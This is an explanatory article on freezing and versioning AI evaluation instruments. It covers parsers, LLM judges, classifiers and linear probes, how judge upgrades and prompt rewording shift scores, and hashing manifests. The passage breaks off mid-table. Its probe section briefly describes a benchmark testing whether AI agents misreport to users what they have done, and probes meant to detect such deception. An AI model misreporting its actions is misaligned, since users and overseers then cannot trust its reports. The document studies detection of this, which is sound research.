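# Versioning and Freezing Measurement Instruments in AI Evaluation and Probing Research

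## What counts as a measuring instrument in an AI evaluation, and what does freezing it mean?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and scoring its responses. Developers, governments and researchers use the scores to compare models and to track one model over time. Most evaluations of language models now run automatically, with a program or a second model scoring the responses. NIST, the US standards agency, calls tests of this kind "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

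If a patient weighs two kilos less than at the last visit, but the clinic has bought a new scale since then, the patient may not have lost weight. Similarly, if a model's score falls after evaluators change their marking software, the model may not have got worse. Researchers guard against this uncertainty by freezing the measuring instrument, which means fixing it at a stated time and treating any later change as a new version. To do this, they need to know all the instrument's parts, and there are more of them than people usually think to write down.

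### From item to score

GSM8K is a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. One item consists of a problem and its reference answer, say 18. The evaluators wrap the problem in a prompt with instructions about how to reply. The model writes an output, perhaps six lines of working that end in "so the total is $18". A parser, a small piece of code, extracts the 18, and a grader compares it with the reference answer. Here the grader returns right or wrong. For an essay, it might return 7 out of 10, which a threshold then turns into a pass or a fail. The instrument ends once the item has a finished score. The analysis code then uses the finished scores to compute averages, margins of error and figures.

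Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole chain as one nested function. For a benchmark *b* and a model *m*, the reported score is

S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))

where D is the dataset, P the prompt, I the inference step (running the model), E the extraction and scoring of answers, and A the aggregation into one figure. The instrument covers D, P and E, along with the settings inside I. The analysis code is A.

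The parser is part of the measuring instrument, though many people would class it as analysis because it runs after the model has finished, often in the same script as the averages. Code usually belongs to the instrument if it needs the model's output, and to the analysis if it needs only the finished scores. Changing the parser changes the item scores themselves, whereas changing how an average is computed leaves them intact, so anyone can recompute the old figure.

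The choice of parser alone can change a model's measured accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, stored one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems and ran three plausible parsers over them. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases like "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

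The rule for handling answers that the parser can't read is also part of the instrument, though programmers often bury it in the averaging code. Berriche and colleagues found a cybersecurity task whose released code dropped unreadable answers from the denominator. One model, Gemma-4, gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, and so scored 100.0%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. The same question comes up in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, one sample is right, one is wrong, one crashes and one goes unscored, which makes the accuracy 1/2. If Inspect scores the crashed sample's partial work and that work is wrong, the accuracy is 1/3.

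It is harder to say whether generation settings are part of the instrument. Verma ran the same model on the same problems with two limits on answer length. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (word fragments) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends always using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. It allows more flexibility in prompts and inference settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. So scoring should stay the same across a comparison, but generation settings may differ if evaluators want each model's best performance and record what they changed.

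### Benchmarks, judges, classifiers and probes

Four kinds of instrument are common. The most familiar is the benchmark, a fixed set of items with reference answers and a scoring rule.

A judge is a language model used as a grader. Evaluators use judges when answers are too open-ended for a program to check. The judge receives the output and a rubric, which lists the scoring levels and the criteria for each, and replies with a grade. The instrument includes the judge's exact model version, its prompt and rubric, its sampling settings and the parser that extracts the grade from its reply. Small edits to these can change scores greatly. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, the average score of the same eight stored outputs went from 0 to 8 to 10 out of 10 across three versions of the judge.

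A text classifier sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Developers usually train it on labelled examples to return a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it flags text. A general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt can do the same job, and is then very similar to a judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines such a classifier as a prompt paired with a model, whose reply still needs parsing.

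A linear probe does not read text at all. While a language model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. Write h for the list at one chosen layer. The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Researchers find w and b by training on examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive replies. They then pick a threshold T, and the probe flags the text if s > T. For example, suppose h has two entries instead of the usual thousands, with h = (0.5, 0.3), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.2. Then s = 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the probe flags the text at T = 0.4 but not at T = 0.6.

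Kramár and colleagues, who trace linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then compare it with a threshold τ. The conversion doesn't change the decisions, because σ(s) > τ exactly when s > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The method of combining scores from many tokens does affect the decisions. Their linear probe takes the average, while *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum. A single deceptive phrase in a long transcript could therefore determine the result under *AgentDecept*'s method even though it would barely change the average.

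*AgentDecept* also shows why the threshold T must be set before the analysis. The benchmark tests whether AI agents misreport to users what they have done. One of its probes is meant to detect outright false claims, and it was tested on 37 runs with such claims and 295 without. With T set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught seven of the 37 runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37, with w and b unchanged. These rates are rough because 37 cases are few, but readers of a paper that reported "the probe detects deception" without giving T would have learned very little. The usual threshold-free summary, the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, would not have helped, because it was 0.979 for this probe whatever the threshold.

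Zhang and colleagues replayed the Gemini models' transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than Gemini's. The instrument therefore includes an entire language model, and freezing the instrument means freezing that model too.

### A falling score

Suppose a team asks a model 500 open-ended questions in March, and a judge passes 350 of the answers, or 70%. In June the team asks the model's current release the same questions, and 64% of the answers pass. The team then remembers that it replaced the judge in May. It has the new judge mark the saved March answers, and 63% pass.

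| | March judge | June judge |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 70% | 63% |
| June answers | not scored | 64% |

The reported fall from 70% to 64% compares diagonally opposite cells of the table, which differ in both model and judge, so by itself it is no evidence about either. The top row compares two judges on the same answers, so the model cannot have caused the seven-point drop there. Zhang and Yang (2026) use this logic in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, where they freeze both the objects and the weights of each judge so that any systematic difference in scores comes from the instrument. The right-hand column compares the two models' answers under the same judge, and there the score rises by one point. Together, the two changes account for the reported six-point fall (−7 + 1 = −6).

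The team can now withdraw the claim that the model got worse, but it should be more cautious about claiming that the model improved, because one point is only five answers out of 500. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about three points. Comparing the answers question by question is more sensitive. But even if exactly five questions changed, all for the better, five changes that were equally likely to go either way would all go the same way one time in sixteen.

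The table also does not show which judge is right. The June judge may be too harsh, or the March judge may have been too generous, and only human labels can settle that. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies this problem for companies that monitor live products with a judge, and proposes keeping an anchor set of fixed, human-labeled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes to the product do not affect those items, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels means the judge has changed. The March answers also show that the marking changed, but without human labels they cannot show the direction of the error.

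The empty cell also matters. If the March judge would have passed 75% of the June answers, the model gained five points by the old standard and one by the new, so there is no single "judge effect" to subtract. A net loss of 35 passes in the top row could mean that 35 answers went from pass to fail, or that 85 did while 50 went from fail to pass, in which case the June judge is applying quite a different standard. A judge's verdicts can also vary between runs, so it would be sensible to run each judge twice on the same answers before drawing conclusions from small gaps.

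All of this depends on the team having kept the March answers. Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring from re-generation. Re-scoring reuses stored outputs, so it isolates the effect of a changed scoring step exactly, while re-generation produces new outputs and so reintroduces variation from the model itself. Inspect supports re-scoring directly. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that applies a different scorer to a stored log and, by default, keeps the old scores beside the new ones.

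### Freezing, pinning, versioning and registering

People use these four words loosely, but a study can do any one of the things they describe without the others. Pinning means calling a named version of a model or software package instead of whichever is current. A team can pin its judge and still edit the rubric every week. Versioning means labeling each state of the instrument so that every result can be traced to the state that produced it. The International Network suggests labels such as v1.0.0, in which the first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for additions or adjustments and the third for bug fixes. These labels show the kind of edit, not its effect on scores. Replacing Verma's loose parser with his last-number rule would probably count as a bug fix, but it would raise accuracy by 36 points.

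Freezing an instrument means committing not to change it after a set date. The timing matters because evaluators who freeze too early lock in their mistakes. The International Network accepts that a rubric may need work once the first outputs come in, but wants evaluators to tune it on separate items from those they report. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final run.

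Registering a plan means putting it on record before the results exist. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for registering AI evaluations. The plan is "not carved in stone", but evaluators document and justify any departures from it. A registered plan can still leave the instrument unfixed, for example by naming a judge without its version. Zhang and Yang fixed their judges by revision hash, a fingerprint of the exact files, and also registered each stage before generating its scores, recording later amendments in a dated log.

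### Fixed file, fixed behaviour, fixed meaning

A frozen instrument may be fixed in one sense but not in another. Its file is fixed if every byte is unchanged. Its behaviour is fixed if it gives the same scores to the same objects, which means there is no instrument drift. The meaning of its scores is fixed if a given score still stands for the same thing, such as skill at arithmetic.

A judge's behaviour can change even if the team's prompt and rubric stay the same, because the company that serves the judge may replace the underlying model. Li worries about this case. Keeping the model's weights on one's own machine does not fully solve the problem. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five inference engines, the software that runs the weights, with weights and prompts held constant. The study covered a model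 under test, but a judge also runs on an inference engine.

A benchmark can stop measuring what it was meant to measure even when its files and behaviour stay the same. Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark, RedSage-Bench, that stops each answer at the first line break. This is harmless for a model that replies on its first line, but Qwen3.6 begins with a passage of reasoning. The rule cut it off before it had answered, and the scorer marked the empty outputs wrong, as it would for any model. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark, SecEval, set a limit of five tokens per answer, but Microsoft's Azure service accepts no limit below 16. Every request to GPT-5.4 failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because stray letters in the error messages happened to match the answer key. With a limit of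 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Checking the benchmarks' files would not have revealed either problem.

The file can also change without affecting the instrument's behaviour, as when a programmer rewrites a parser for speed and every score stays the same. Correcting a wrong reference answer changes both the file and the behaviour, and brings the score closer to what its authors meant it to measure.

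Each sense needs its own check. Comparing hashes is enough to check the file. To check behaviour, evaluators have to score the same stored objects again. Meaning has no mechanical test, so people have to read outputs and judge whether the scores make sense. Berriche and colleagues say that they studied reliability, and that a consistent benchmark can still fail to measure its intended ability. When a paper reports that its instrument was frozen, it is safest to assume that this refers to the file.

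### Choosing the instrument after seeing the results

Freezing an instrument also helps prevent researchers from trying several and reporting whichever one finds a difference. Suppose there is no real difference between two groups of texts, and a researcher tests for one at the usual 5% level. With one instrument, the chance of a false finding is 5%. If the researcher can choose among ten instruments with independent errors, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty, it is about 64%. This formula is only a guide, because real instruments share many of their errors. Real instruments can also be biased, in which case even a single one may produce false findings far more than 5% of the time.

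Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt could produce a false positive. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Of the hypotheses with no true effect, 94.4% were statistically significant under at least one of the combinations of model and prompt wording they tried. They compare this with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. P-hacking leaves the data unchanged, but changing the model or prompt changes the data, so an auditor who checks only the analysis code will find nothing wrong. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model and prompt beforehand and reporting every combination tried.

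The 94.4% is the share of cases in which a determined researcher could have found a false result. Freezing the instrument before unblinding, when the analysts first see the results, removes that opportunity but doesn't improve a poor instrument. Baumann and colleagues estimate that even well-meaning researchers using the best models tested would reach a wrong conclusion on about 31% of hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by finding one that doesn't exist. Researchers should therefore check an instrument against human labels before freezing it.

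## How far do scores move when the grader is replaced?

In the example of the 500 questions, a new judge lowered the pass rate by seven points on answers that had not changed. In 2026 several research groups measured this effect with real judges by keeping the graded texts fixed and changing only the judge's version or prompt. Average scores often moved by several tenths of a standard deviation, and in one case by 13% of the whole scale, but they rose about as often as they fell. In some cases the new judge ranked the texts differently or gave nearly all of them the same score, which a change in the average does not reveal.

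### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a short formula. The score that version v gives to a text x is

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v·z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of x on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, b_v is a constant, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the total into a mark. The formula looks like a linear probe's, but nobody can observe z, w or b inside a judge, so researchers can only infer from the scores which of them has changed.

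Suppose proposal A rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while proposal B rates 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, b = 0, and g as the identity function, A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.9. If a new version raises b to 1, the scores become 7.8 and 6.9. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin. A still scores higher, and subtracting 1 recovers the old scores.

If the new version instead swaps the weights, A scores 5.2 and B scores 7.1, so their order changes. No formula applied to the old scores can undo this, because two proposals with the same old score may now get different ones. Finally, g may flatten, say to g(u) = 7 + 0.1(u − 6). A then gets 7.08 and B gets 6.99, so a judge that reports whole numbers gives both a 7. The scores have lost resolution, and no recalibration can recover the difference.

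The average of the two scores would rise by 1 in the first case, fall by 0.2 in the second and rise by 0.65 in the third. Someone who saw only the average could not tell which kind of change had happened.

### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang looked for these changes in three upgrades of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. The upgrades from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 and from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 kept the model size the same, while Gemma 4 was slightly larger than Gemma 3. As judges, the models scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, which human reviewers had already rated. The main comparison used 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

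They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.61 means that about 80% of pairs keep their order. They also had each judge score the proposals twice to measure the ordinary variation between runs. A version change is detectable in the ranking only if τ between versions is lower than τ between two runs of the same version.

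| | Qwen 3.5→3.6 | Gemma 3→4 | Mistral Small 3.1→3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean score | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| τ between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| τ between two runs, old version | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| τ between two runs, new version | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |

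The change between Qwen versions comes closest to adding a constant to every score. The mean moved clearly, and the versions disagreed about the ranking of proposals only a little more than two runs of Qwen 3.6 did. The shift still varied a lot between proposals, and a straight-line correction fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of that variation. Much of the variation was probably noise, since the shifts measured in two separate passes correlated at only 0.25.

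Gemma's mean score changed little between versions because shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the top third. The confidence interval for the change in the mean includes zero, so a team that checked only the average might have concluded that nothing had happened. Gemma 4 also seems to be the better judge, since its scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An upgrade can therefore improve an instrument and still make its scores incomparable with the old ones.

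Mistral 3.2 distinguished between proposals less well than 3.1 did. It gave 93% of them the same score, though it still wrote a specific justification for each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), so the failure seems to occur when it converts its assessment into a score. Mistral 3.1 was already a poor instrument, with a τ of only 0.34 with itself.

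Mistral's 59% turnover needs careful interpretation. If 93% of proposals share a score, at most 7% can be above it, so a tie-breaking rule has to fill at least 23 of every 30 places in the top 30%. Zhang and Yang's comparison with repeated runs also implies turnover of about 38% for Qwen, 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, which differs from the figures in the table. These rates exceed the average turnover between two runs of the same version by 12, 35 and 14 percentage points, respectively. By that measure, Gemma's upgrade changed the selection most, even though its mean score moved least.

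### Giving both versions the same facts

A newer model may know more about the proposals, for example because its training data included the published papers. If so, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this on Qwen and Gemma. A third model extracted a packet of neutral facts from each proposal, and both versions received the same packet. In another condition, they received a placebo packet of similar form, containing general statements about the field but no information about the proposal.

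On the 80 Qwen proposals in this test, the gap between versions was 0.32 SD with no packet, 0.24 with a packet of relevant facts and 0.15 with an irrelevant placebo packet. On 48 Gemma proposals, the corresponding gaps were 0.26, 0.23 and 0.15. The irrelevant packets closed at least as much of the gap as the relevant ones, so any effect the packets had probably came from the change in prompt format. Without the placebo condition, the drop from 0.32 to 0.24 could have been mistaken for evidence that missing knowledge explained part of the shift.

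Zhang and Yang also tried attaching short lists of a proposal's defects, based on reviewers' comments. These seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen, but a registered replication on Mistral found no such effect. With 33 proposals and an interval from −0.49 to +0.33 SD, the replication could not rule out a sizeable effect. When a clean proposal was given another proposal's defects, the old Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points and the new one by 0.30. The upgrade had changed how strongly the judge reacted to irrelevant criticism, which is hard to explain by knowledge of the proposal.

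The test was limited because the fact packets covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had confirmed, and the defect lists covered 29%. A full briefing by an expert might bring two versions closer together. In an exploratory check, another model compared the old and new justifications for proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point. It found the same substance in 46% of the Qwen cases, but in only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. The versions may therefore differ in their assessments as well as in how they convert them to scores, which means z may change along with w, b and g.

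### Severity, and why correlation hides it

Exam researchers use the term "severity" for a marker's tendency to score low or high. In the formula, it corresponds mostly to b. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it for 12 judges from four providers on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from the public ASAP collection.

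On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a range of 219 points for the same essays. Two trained people marked each of the English essays, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15–33% of it. Eleven judges will spread more than two people, but Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times larger.

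All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores on the Portuguese essays, from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation can't detect severity because its formula uses only each score's distance from the average:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

If a judge takes 189 points off every score, the average also falls by 189, so each score's distance from the average stays the same and the correlation with human scores doesn't change. Suppose people give three essays 500, 620 and 700 points. A judge that adds 30 to each and a judge that subtracts 189 from each both have a correlation of 1 with the human scores. But with a pass mark of 600, the people and the first judge pass two essays, and the second judge passes none. Something similar happened with Amazon's Nova Lite, which scored essays an average of 148 points below the human scores. With the same pass mark, 56% of the essays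 passed on the human scores and failed on Nova Lite's.

Sunkavalli then compared five pairs of older and newer judges. Severity changed in all five, by 19 to 133 points, and each change was larger than chance would plausibly produce. The largest change was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which lowered scores by 133 points. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.53, so a team that watched only the correlation would have seen a small improvement.

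Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli registered a hypothesis of "silent drift", which predicted that an upgrade would change severity but not agreement with people. Sunkavalli measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. The hypothesis failed, as kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs and the result for the fifth was inconclusive.

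Unlike correlation, kappa responds to a constant offset. It rose when an upgrade brought the judge closer to the human average and fell when an upgrade took it further away. Nova Lite's successor was closer, at 23 points too low, and kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.33. The upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 moved the judge further away, and kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25. In the inconclusive pair, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the average went from 30 points too high to 40 too low. The two judges were about equally far from the human average, and kappa was 0.38 for both despite the 71-point shift. So kappa can barely change during a large drift if the judge moves from one side of the human average to a similar distance on the other.

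### Does a newer judge give more correct verdicts?

Severity matters less when a judge only has to choose the better of two responses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measures how often such choices matched reference verdicts in three datasets. It covers two upgrade paths: Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and MiniMax releases M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7.

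Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges showed a reliable gain in accuracy after correction for multiple tests, both for the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. This step raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, and also raised it on a sample of user votes from Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none of these changes was significant even without the correction. On PandaLM, a set of general-purpose comparisons, the largest Qwen3 judge was no more accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%).

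Two equally accurate judges can still disagree often. If each is right on 86% of pairs but they never err on the same pair, they disagree on 28% of them. The judges also differed in position bias. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32% of its LLMBar verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, while MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. The better judges were less biased, but replacing one could still change which systems benefit from being shown first.

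### Editing the prompt

Li compared changing the grader model with changing its prompt, using the same items and scores rescaled from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average helpfulness score by 0.064. Keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro but telling it to save the top mark for flawless work, and to choose the lower mark when in doubt, lowered it by 0.152. The new prompt changed the average score more than the new model did on seven of nine scoring criteria across two datasets.

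Verdicts change even when a prompt edit is meant to change nothing, which is more worrying than the expected drop in scores when a prompt asks for stricter marking. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings, for example asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". It also repeated the original wording to subtract each judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement by a further 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The further loss was 6 points for factual accuracy, 5 for choosing the preferred response and 3 for choosing the more relevant passage. Only the first two clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect.

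Individual judges differed widely from these averages. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence ratings every time the same prompt was repeated, but only 67% of its ratings stayed the same when the prompt was reworded. A repeat test alone would have made it look perfectly stable. Part of the rewording effect might come from differences in meaning, since Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have independent people check that each pair of instructions meant the same thing.

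In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had people rate whether their prompt wordings asked for the same task, and the wordings scored 76 out of 100. The judges' chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 when the prompt was unchanged, but fell to between 0.26 and 0.69 across five wordings, depending on the task. The wording could also change which model ranked first. When judges scored four models on factual question answering, models changed rank in 43% of the comparisons between wordings, but on one set of dialogues the ranking never changed. The rankings used 100 examples per task, so models of similar quality could easily switch places.

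Here too, correlation with human scores barely showed the effect of prompt wording. In the three datasets where Subasic and colleagues could check it, the correlations for the default and best wordings differed by at most 0.02. Two prompts can make different mistakes on individual texts and still correlate equally well with human scores overall.

The effect of a prompt edit also depends on the judge's version. Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt for both Mistral judges and tested them on 48 proposals. The share of proposals that got Mistral 3.2's most common score fell from 90% to 65%, and the spread of its scores grew from 0.31 to 0.53 points. The spread for Mistral 3.1 hardly changed (0.94 to 0.87). Mistral 3.2's collapse was therefore partly due to how that version responded to the original prompt. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* compared three judge prompts on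 the same eight outputs. The judge marked all eight as structural failures with the first prompt and none with the later two. Eight outputs are too few to show how common such a large change is.

Judges sometimes fail to follow changes in their instructions, however. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations, using rubrics that a model had rewritten to reverse their criteria. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict each time, but it did so for only 17% of responses written by Gemma and 32% of those written by Llama. Some of the rewritten rubrics may not have been exact reversals, but that is unlikely to explain such low rates. Evaluators therefore can't assume that correcting a rubric will change the scores accordingly, or that a cosmetic edit will leave them unchanged.

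### Are newer judges stricter?

People who run evaluations often expect a newer judge to score more harshly. The studies by Zhang and Yang, Sunkavalli and Li include ten judge upgrades that can test this.

| Upgrade | Texts | Change in mean score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5→3.6 | Research proposals | 0.33 SD higher | Zhang and Yang |
| Gemma 3→4 | Research proposals | 0.11 SD lower (uncertain) | Zhang and Yang |
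| Mistral Small 3.1→3.2 | Research proposals | 0.45 SD higher | Zhang and Yang |
| GPT-5.4→5.5 | Research proposals | 0.73 SD lower | Zhang and Yang |
| Claude Sonnet 4→4.5 | Portuguese essays | 45 points higher | Sunkavalli |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5→4.6 | Portuguese essays | 133 points lower | Sunkavalli |
| Claude Opus 4.5→4.6 | Portuguese essays | 19 points lower | Sunkavalli |
| Nova Lite→Nova 2 Lite | Portuguese essays | 125 points higher | Sunkavalli |
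| Llama 3.3→Llama 4 Maverick | Portuguese essays | 71 points lower | Sunkavalli |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro→3.5 Flash | Chat responses, summaries | Up to 0.07 higher on a 0–1 scale | Li |

Five of the newer judges were stricter and five were more lenient, so newer judges are not always stricter. They could still usually be stricter, because even if these ten upgrades were a random sample of all upgrades, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are stricter would run from 19% to 81%. The sample is also not random, since the researchers chose models they could use and three of the ten are Claude upgrades. The Gemini pair also moves from a Pro model to a Flash model, and for hosted models such as GPT and Claude, the provider's serving software may have changed along with the model.

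Data on more upgrades would help but might not produce a useful rule, because the direction of the score change depends on what the judge is marking. Sonnet 4.6 was stricter than Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays, by 13% of the scale, but more lenient on Sunkavalli's English essays, by about 3% of the scale on average. The English result is less secure, because rewording the English rubric considerably changed the judges' ranking by strictness.

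Zhang and Yang saw the same dependence when they gave their open-weight judges 48 pieces of code to review. Qwen's shift towards leniency almost vanished. Mistral 3.2 had given 93% of proposals the same score, but it gave its most common score to only 31% of the code. It also told correct code from faulty code nearly as well as its predecessor. Testing the upgrade only on code would not have revealed its collapse on proposals.

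The size of a shift can be just as hard to generalize, even between texts of the same kind. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on 48 specially chosen proposals but 0.73 SD stricter on the wider pool, where the two versions disagreed on whether a third of the proposals met an acceptance mark of 6. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the chosen proposals (0.30 SD) than in the pool (0.11 SD). A published figure for an upgrade is therefore a poor basis for correcting another team's scores. The team has to have both versions mark its own texts with the prompt it will use.

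## How can the instrument be kept fixed while the analysis code changes?

Researchers keep editing their analysis code long after the last answer has come in. They correct a margin of error, regroup the items or add a figure, and most of these edits are harmless. But the parser, the threshold and the rule for unreadable answers often sit in the same scripts, so someone who is tidying up a chart can change the scores without noticing. A team can prevent this with ordinary software tools:

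1. Save every raw output, and never overwrite one.
2. Keep the instrument's files in one folder and the analysis code in another.
3. Compute a hash of each instrument file and list the hashes in a manifest.
4. Make the analysis code recompute the hashes each time it runs, and stop if one differs from the manifest.
5. After each change to the code, score a small stored set of outputs again and require the same scores as before.

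This protects a careful team against accidental changes to the file. Convincing outsiders is harder, because a hash doesn't show when the file was created or whether it is any good.

### Storing the raw outputs

A raw output is the model's full reply before any parsing. In append-only storage, programs can add records but cannot alter or delete old ones, so a new parser writes its scores to a new file beside the old scores. It is also worth saving the exact request, the model name the service returned, the token count and the reason the model stopped. If a judge did the scoring, the team should keep the judge's whole reply as well as the grade.

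These extras can reveal errors that don't show in the scores. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) began with an experiment in which new code around a small language model seemed to raise its accuracy, and the gain appeared again on fresh questions. An audit then compared each request's token count with the expected count and found that the program had been sending the model the reference answers. Repeating the experiment could not have revealed this, because every request had the same fault.

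Stored outputs can be rescored when the analysis code changes, but running a model on corrected inputs requires the model itself. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained small classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts. They saved a prediction for every item and later recomputed every reported number from those files, but they did not keep the trained models. They discovered that one scoring script had wrapped each test prompt in the same template twice. Because repairing the affected comparison would have required training the models again, they dropped it.

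A parser can also affect which outputs exist. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked language models how likely a statement was before and after they learned something new. If the parser could not read a reply, the program sent the question once more. After a trial run, Jhang rewrote the parser, looking at the kinds of formatting failure but not at the probabilities. On the final data, the new parser could read 98.9% of the first replies from one model, OLMo-2, and the old parser could read 58%. With the old parser, the program would have repeated 42% of its questions to that model. Rescoring cannot produce those second replies, so a parser that triggers repeat questions has to be frozen before data collection starts.

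### What a hash guarantees

SHA-256, the usual choice, takes a file of any length and returns a 256-bit hash, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes give the same hash on every computer. A file containing only the word "hello" has a hash that begins 2cf24dba. If an editor adds a line break after the word, the hash begins 5891b5b5, and the rest of it changes just as much.

There are about 10^77 possible hashes and no limit to the number of possible files, so some different files must share a hash, but nobody can find them in practice. An accidental edit has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of leaving the hash unchanged. Replacing a frozen rubric with a different file that has the same hash would take about 2^256 attempts by trial and error. Preparing two matching files in advance is easier, since any matching pair will do, but still takes about 2^128 attempts, or 3 × 10^38.

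These figures assume there is no shortcut, which no one has proved for SHA-256. The older function SHA-1 did have one, and in 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

The guarantee also weakens if authors shorten the hash. Alderete and colleagues print the first 16 digits for each of their analysis plans, which is ample protection against accidents. But a dishonest author could produce two contradictory plans that share 16 digits in about 2^32 (four billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in under an hour. There is no reason to suspect that here. Printing all 64 digits makes this infeasible and only requires a longer line. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding assistants change their manner over long sessions, prints all 64.

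### A manifest for five files

Suppose a team uses a judge to grade answers and a probe to flag deceptive ones. Its manifest might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight digits to fit the table:

| File | Contents | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| rubric.txt | The judge's instructions, sent word for word | 7d10c3e2 |
| parser.py | Code that extracts the grade from the judge's reply | b84f09a6 |
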